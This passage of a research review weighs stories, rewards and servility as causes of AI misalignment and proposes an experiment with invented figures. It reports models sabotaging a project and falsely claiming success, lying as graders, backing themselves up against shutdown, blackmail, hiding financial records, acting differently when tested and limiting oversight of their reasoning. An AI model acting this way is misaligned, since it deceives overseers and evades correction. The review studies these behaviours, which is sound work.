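Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* used stories in which a helper's body language suggests a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never mentions it and gives good advice. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories. It had picked up a preference that appeared only in the narration. A dislike of spreadsheets is a mild example of a hidden transcript, but a model could presumably learn a stronger one in the same way.

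The researchers also found that the Assistant is more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resemble it. They gave helpful and dismissive characters different odd habits, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. If this holds for stories about machines, a robot that is courteous and useful before it revolts may influence the Assistant more than Skynet, which rarely speaks.

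These experiments give concentrated doses of text to a model that has already been through post-training. A few robot stories scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens could have a much weaker effect. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn from characters other than AIs. *Social Priors* (2026) shows that documents describing AI users also change how models trust and cooperate.

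### Rewards as a rival explanation

The rival explanation is that models misbehave because training encourages it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to complete them by any means will treat a shutdown as another obstacle, even if its training data contained no science fiction. The reasoning about American interests fits this explanation as well as it fits the one based on stories, since the model's stated objection is that it will be unable to finish its job.

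Kutasov and colleagues rejected the reward explanation partly because a smaller model's misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off when Anthropic put it through a reduced version of post-training. But that version concentrated on alignment data. The result is fair evidence that Anthropic's alignment training had not accidentally taught blackmail, but much weaker evidence about rewards for coding and other skills, which were the more likely causes. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

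*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the influence of rewards. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and nobody can tell which it has learned as long as the two are the same. To separate them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They gave one copy invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and gave the other copy documents saying the reverse.

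Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning had made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, sometimes against its developers' interests.

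A model that breaks a promise to get a higher score from a grader is obeying the wrong master, not rebelling. Reward-seeking can therefore explain much misalignment without any influence from stories about rebellious robots like Radius. It less clearly explains the blackmail, because o3 was a different model and breaking a promise is different from blackmail. Measuring blackmail at intervals during a training run like o3's would test the explanation more directly.

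The experiment also shows how text and rewards can work together. The documents described what the grader rewarded, and reinforcement learning had made that information relevant to o3's behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a more general connection. In a simple simulation, a trait that tended to accompany high-scoring actions became more common even though it did not affect the score. A trait absent from every action at the start could not spread. Pretraining might therefore supply a character that rewards then make common.

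A hypothetical example shows when the stories would matter. Suppose a model acts like a scheming machine from fiction in 1 percent of its attempts at a task, or in 5 percent if it has read more such fiction. Suppose also that scheming scores slightly better than honesty, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of scheming by 1.1. Scheming will then make up half of all attempts after about 48 rounds in the first case and 31 in the second. That 17-round difference would soon become irrelevant in a long training run. If scheming scores worse than honesty, it becomes rarer whatever the model has read. The share stays at 1 or 5 percent only if both score the same.

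Stories should therefore have most influence on behaviour that training neither rewards nor punishes. The blackmail tests may have been such a case, if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the gap in Claude's safety training. So the influence of fiction could shrink as developers train models on a wider range of tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses another simplified model, suggests that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, gives more importance to the traits a model starts with, because those that are already common can grow fastest. All of these calculations greatly simplify real training.

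### What newer models do wrong

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, but those scores may overstate the improvement. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. Anthropic had also trained that model on scenarios similar to the test. OpenAI likewise warns that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such evaluations.

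Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six developers, and few of those they found resemble the blackmail. In one simulation, a company founder asks an AI agent to tidy up the records of a business that is closing, including a line showing $35,000 going to himself. DeepSeek V4 did harm by complying in all 20 runs, altering records in a way that could hide evidence, and GPT-5.5 did the same in 13. In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 acted against the founder by using his laptop to warn the investors.

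In another simulation, which comes closer to an uprising, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a project to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected that this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced a file with zeros, so that the procedure appeared to work but changed nothing, and then reported success. It covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the eleven other models acted covertly, and it did so once.

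The Gemini case shares several elements with the uprising plot, including a capable servant, an unheeded complaint and a secret revolt on behalf of another machine. A model that cared only about its score would probably have run the procedure as ordered. But the complaint came from the scenario, in which Gemini had already objected, much as the idea of Bing's hidden self came from Kevin Roose. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for situations that would produce such failures. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

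Claude models behaved in a similar way when they had to grade other AIs. Claude Mythos Preview read transcripts in which a model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to say whether the model had followed its instructions. Mythos Preview answered falsely 86 percent of the time when told that a truthful answer would be used to train such refusals away, and 17 percent of the time when told that a truthful answer would protect them.

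The models were defending something they treated as right, which they might have learned from stories about sympathetic machines, from human ethics or from their developers' efforts to give them principles. Neither stories about evil robots nor a desire for reward explains this very well. But self-preservation still occurs. In another simulation, Gemini received an order to shut down gracefully and began by backing itself up, reasoning, "I can't risk being deleted."

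### Separating the uprising plot from other stories

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues distinguished stories about servants who revolt from other writing about bad AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed both, and the added documents varied whether an AI behaved well or badly, not whether it had first been a loyal servant. The fiction in *Teaching Claude Why* improved the model's general picture of AI, so it cannot show whether any particular older story, such as those about Skynet, HAL or Radius, had made that picture worse.

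A study could separate these influences by giving copies of one model different stories that end in the same harmful act, such as deceiving an employer to avoid removal. The culprit would be an AI that had served faithfully for years in one collection, an AI that had never served anybody in another, and a human employee in a third. If the stories about the faithful AI had the largest effect on the Assistant, the uprising plot would have an influence of its own. If the stories about the human employee had just as much effect, the problem would be stories about cornered people rather than robot fiction.

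The results of *Alignment Pretraining* suggest putting the stories near the end of pretraining, where bad examples did the most damage, and checking whether the effect survives post-training. The researchers would also need to train several copies of the model on each collection, since the differences might be small. Because a faithful servant in a story is usually both helpful and submissive, a separate experiment would still have to establish which quality the model connects with revolt.

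## Whether servility itself brings resentment into a language model

To show that servility brings resentment into a language model, researchers would have to make one copy of a model more servile than another, change nothing else, and find more hostility in the more servile copy. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest studies map the characters a model can play, or change something other than servility, such as whether the model claims to have feelings.

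### The Assistant among 275 characters

A model that had learned obedience and revolt as one character might represent the Assistant and the rebel in similar ways. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent different characters. Each model answered 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, from a gamer to an oracle. As a model answers, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Averaging these over a character's answers gave that character a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

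In all three models, characters differed most along an axis with figures such as bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The Assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues also pushed the activations of pretrained models towards that end and had the models complete the words "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often. A therapist helps people for a living and can still tell them they are wrong, so these roles linked to the Assistant are helpful without being servile.

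No servant, slave or rebel appears in the rankings of the roles nearest to and farthest from the Assistant. The trait rankings are more informative, with "bitter" and "subversive" towards the far end and "calm" and "conscientious" near the Assistant. But Nardo, who proposed the Waluigi effect, would expect the rebel to be the Assistant's opposite, and argued that a model can easily turn a character into its opposite. In Gemma, one of the main dimensions along which traits differ runs from "accommodating" to "dominant" and "arrogant". This could be evidence that the model keeps accommodation and dominance separate, or that it would have to reverse only one dimension to switch between them.

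Qwen's map contains one hint of a link between machines and treachery. On its third most important dimension, "robot" appears beside hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler, at the opposite end from caregivers and counsellors. Lu and colleagues tentatively interpret this dimension as running from empathetic to blunt, which would explain the robot's position without any link to treachery. The Assistant is well away from both ends.

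The personas a model adopts when it stops being the Assistant are better evidence of resentment, or its absence, than how far they lie from the Assistant on a map. Lu and colleagues changed Qwen's activations while it played a person who debugs software. Normally it gave its name as Qwen. When pushed away from the Assistant, it became Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. A stronger push turned it into "C-17", who prays "to the god of the code". At the extreme, Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical. If there were a rebellious persona beneath the Assistant, these pushes would have been a good chance to reveal it, but none of these personas was rebellious.

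Other characters can still be dangerous. The farther a role took a model from the Assistant, the more often the model then answered harmful requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon did more harm.

Lu and colleagues then tested which conversations move a model away from the Assistant when no one alters its activations. Other AI systems played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. In one message that had this effect, the simulated user accused the model of "still performing" a routine about being constrained by its training, much as Roose pressed Bing's chatbot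 about its hidden self.

Conversations about philosophy moved the models further from the Assistant than long coding sessions did, which is the opposite of what should have happened if taking orders built up resentment. However, the simulated users were not especially demeaning, and a model can move away from the Assistant without resenting anybody.

The same conversations are evidence against Nardo's claim that a model that becomes the rebel stays that way. The latest user message predicted a model's position well, and the model's previous position was a much weaker predictor. A model that had drifted could apparently return when a user asked it for a checklist, as Bing's chatbot did when Roose asked for help buying a rake.

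### Giving a model an inner life

In *R.U.R.*, Dr. Gall alters the robots' nerves and waits to see what happens. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Consciousness Cluster* with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. They trained it on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious and have feelings while still describing itself as an AI, then tested it on 20 preferences the examples had not covered.

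The model's outputs now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed dislike of having people monitor its reasoning, a desire for lasting memory and more independence, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. They showed no clear new wish for a body.

These preferences also affected what GPT-4.1 did. In one task, a simulated user asked it to contribute changes to a proposal for inspecting the reasoning of AI models, and it sometimes openly added clauses to limit the inspection. It still helped with tasks that it said went against its preferences, and Chua and colleagues did not see it sabotage any of them. In one of ten versions of a misalignment test, it sometimes wrote that it wanted unlimited autonomy, but said this was so that it could keep assisting users.

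This is the awakening step of the uprising plot, but no uprising follows. The servant acquires an inner life, or at least talks as if it had one, objects to being switched off, and proposes an amendment. It behaves much more like Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man", who takes his case to court, than like Radius.

The new preferences may not come from stories about robots at all. A reader of the study pointed out that people generally connect consciousness with moral worth, and that wishes for privacy, autonomy and survival follow naturally from it. But a version of the model that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from one that claimed to be a conscious AI. The model had evidently learned something specific to conscious machines, though it could have learned this as easily from philosophy as from science fiction.

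Most of the tests measured what the model wrote about its preferences, which may not match what it would do in a real job. The shifts were weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. An untrained GPT-4.1 told to act as if it were conscious shifted much more than the trained one, so the training may have taught the model to play a part it already knew. The experiment shows that a model can serve and claim an inner life without revolting, but because every version had the same kind of work to do, it can't show what effect more servility would have.

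In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training models in two opposite directions. They rewarded five small models for giving human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded copies of them for answers that were not human-like. Some questions were about the difference between true feelings and a public persona, so rewarding human-like answers encouraged the models to claim something like a hidden transcript.

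One question asked whether the model felt anxious that its existence would end. The human-like version of Qwen3-4B wrote that it did, and called awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human", although the human-like models said they were AI when someone asked directly. The machine-like version answered that its purpose was to process information and assist with tasks. It could have been Sulla, the robot typist in *R.U.R.*

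Ishikawa and colleagues gave both versions standard tests of reasoning, bias and truthfulness, and most of the differences were small. The human-like models did slightly worse on a test of common misconceptions. They did slightly better, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, at answering correctly when users volunteered opinions, some of them wrong. This improvement is weak evidence that a model that claims to have a self defers slightly less. None of the tests gave a model anybody to resent or any reason to disobey. The obvious next step would be to test both versions in the blackmail scenario, though models this small may not be able to follow it.

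### Traits that arrive together

The linked-character hypothesis requires one trait to bring another with it, and models can learn traits that way. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in 2025 and found that some also wrote that AI should enslave humans, which is close to what Radius tells Helena. Researchers call this spread from one bad habit to many "emergent misalignment".

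Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found features, or recurring patterns in the activations, that became more active in the misaligned versions, and called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made a model answer like a comically evil character. Marks and colleagues add that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the model had learned about such characters before anyone trained it on code.

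The feature responds strongly to prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions by giving it a new personality. Wang and colleagues used its activity alone to tell such prompts from harmless ones and scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that a single internal pattern can represent a whole character. But that character is a stock villain, who need not be a servant, and nothing in these results connects it with service.

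The training is also a poor test of servility, because a model that hides security holes in a user's code is already betraying that user. The models that wrote insecure code because users had asked for it come closer to testing it. These more obedient models were safer than the ones that hid the holes, although agreeing to one odd request is a very mild form of servility.

### Does hiding a feeling teach concealment?

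A servile assistant never complains, and developers could easily train one not to. Marks and colleagues mention the option of training a chatbot to always express eagerness to help and penalizing it for expressing frustration. This training might remove whatever produces the frustration, or it might remove only the words, leaving the chatbot with what James C. Scott called a public transcript, the deference that subordinates show in front of the powerful.

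Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide tools for telling these cases apart. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector, from the model's activations. They could then measure how active the "desperate" or "calm" vector was while the model worked, and strengthen or weaken it. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

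The vectors affect behaviour. In one variant of the blackmail test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. A modest push towards "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and an equal push towards "calm" lowered it to zero. A little more anger also increased blackmail, but a lot more made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage. Desperation doesn't require resentment, so the model's behaviour in this test resembles that of a cornered employee more than that of a resentful servant.

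In some programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, pushing the model towards "desperate" also made it cheat more often. In one example it cheated without writing anything that looked desperate. A model's writing can therefore fail to show what is driving its behavior, even when nobody has trained it to hide anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional language may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach it to conceal them. They add that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy, much as training on insecure code led to a wish for mastery. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it.

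An experiment on forbidden words gives slight support to the idea that servility itself brings resentment into a language model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept stopped naming it, but their text still drifted towards it in meaning. The drift was stronger for "knife", "password" and "self-harm" than for other concepts. The average effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it came from an instruction in the prompt, whereas training might remove a concept more thoroughly or hide it better.

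The results on consciousness do not show that GPT-4.1 had been concealing wishes. It denied having feelings until 600 examples led it to express a whole set of wishes, which a psychoanalytic critic would probably call the return of the repressed. But an instruction led it to express the same wishes more strongly. Since an instruction can also make a model talk like a pirate, the ease of producing a character does not show that it was there all along.

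Researchers could run a better test by training a model to stop expressing frustration and measuring the "frustrated" vector before and after. If the vector stayed just as active while the complaints disappeared, the training would have taught the model to hide the pattern. Researchers could then check whether the model also hid other things more often, such as its mistakes.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, before and after post-training, how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running it. The pretrained model wrote that it would accept the decision and that "My purpose is to serve humans". The post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The "docile" vector was strongly active in both, but "brooding" became strong only after post-training, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell.

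Servility and hostility did not rise together when the pretrained model was compared with the post-trained one. The pretrained model's answer was more servile and less brooding. Across a wider set of questions, post-training also made "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. Post-training changed many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of servility.

The study also makes latent resentment in a language model harder to picture. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the user, the Assistant and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the Assistant, although their methods could have missed one. To stay resentful through a long conversation, a model might have to keep reconstructing the resentment from the earlier text.

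### The missing experiment

A proper experiment would give copies of one pretrained model different stories about machines, matched for length and style. Comparing existing chatbots would not settle the question, because they differ in too many ways and at least one developer, Anthropic, rejects servility in its written guidance for Claude.

In the first collection of stories, a machine humbles itself before its employer for years and then turns on him. In the second, an equally humble machine stays content. In the third, a machine stays loyal to an employer who respects it. In the fourth, a machine that has never served anyone attacks people, doing the same kind of harm as the rebellious servant. A fifth group of copies of the model would read the same amount of text about something else.

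All the copies would then receive the same servile training, in which the Assistant flatters users, apologizes constantly and gives up its own judgement as soon as a user objects. A duplicate set would instead receive collegial training, in which the Assistant does the same tasks equally well but speaks up when it thinks a user is wrong. The duplicates are needed to separate the effect of servility from the effect of the stories.

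The table gives invented figures for how often each model would harm the person it works for, if the linked-character hypothesis were right.

| Stories | After collegial training | After servile training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servile, then rebellious | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Servile and content | 5% | 5% | none |
| Respected and loyal | 5% | 11% | 6 points |
| Rebellious, never a servant | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
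| None about machines | 8% | 14% | 6 points |

The last column matters most. The 6-point increase in the bottom row would mean that servile training makes an ordinary model more hostile, as expected if pretraining has already taught it to link servility with resentment. Stories about rebellious servants strengthen that link, and stories about contented ones remove it. Stories about respected machines also show an AI behaving well, but they don't involve servility, so they leave the increase unchanged. That difference would show that the stories about contented servants had changed what the model associates with servility, rather than just improving its view of machines.

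Other patterns would count against the hypothesis. If servile training did not increase hostility in any row, servility would add nothing, however much the rebel stories raised both columns. If it increased hostility equally in every row, including the one with contented servants, it would be doing harm in some other way, perhaps by weakening the model's judgement in general. An increase in the top row alone would mean that a model can learn the link from a concentrated set of stories but has not learned it from ordinary text. Servile training might even reduce hostility in every row, the opposite of the effect people worry about.

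The scoring would have to separate revolt from obedience that does harm. A servile model would probably be quicker to alter a company's records when its boss asked, as DeepSeek V4 did in the simulation of a closing business. That is a serious fault, but the harm comes from obeying, as it does with Goethe's broom. Only harm that the model does to its employer without orders should count as revolt. The test should also not mention hidden selves or secret goals, since Roose showed how readily a model can build on such hints.

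Researchers would also need signs of resentment short of revolt. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a scoring guide for conversations with hostile users. It separates models that stay composed from those that collapse into self-reproach or lash out, regardless of whether they complete the task. The emotion vectors could be used to check models that stay polite, because the 171 emotions include "docile", "resentful" and "vengeful". If "resentful" and "vengeful" rose after servile training while the model's language remained humble, that would be the closest thing yet to latent resentment in a machine.

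Chance could easily obscure the result. With rates near 20 percent, 250 tests of each model would leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when comparing the increases in two rows, and 1,000 tests would reduce it to about 5. But two training runs on the same text can produce different models, and more tests of one model don't measure that variation. Training five models for each of the ten combinations would take 50 runs. Ishikawa and colleagues completed that many on graphics cards made for gaming, so this is manageable for small models. Larger models, which can handle an office's email, would cost much more to train.

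Testing in more than one language would help show whether a model had learned a character or just a humble style of English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the Assistant's internal pattern in English with its pattern in other languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.92 for the languages with the most resources and 0.71 for those with the fewest. Servility learned in English might therefore carry over well to some languages and poorly to others.

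Finally, half the test users should be polite and half should be contemptuous. Nardo's rebel needs no provocation, so a servile model of that kind should turn on both groups. Marks and colleagues expect resentment to come from mistreatment, so a servile model would mostly harm the contemptuous users. If the collegial models turned on those users as often as the servile models did, the cause would be the insults rather than servility.
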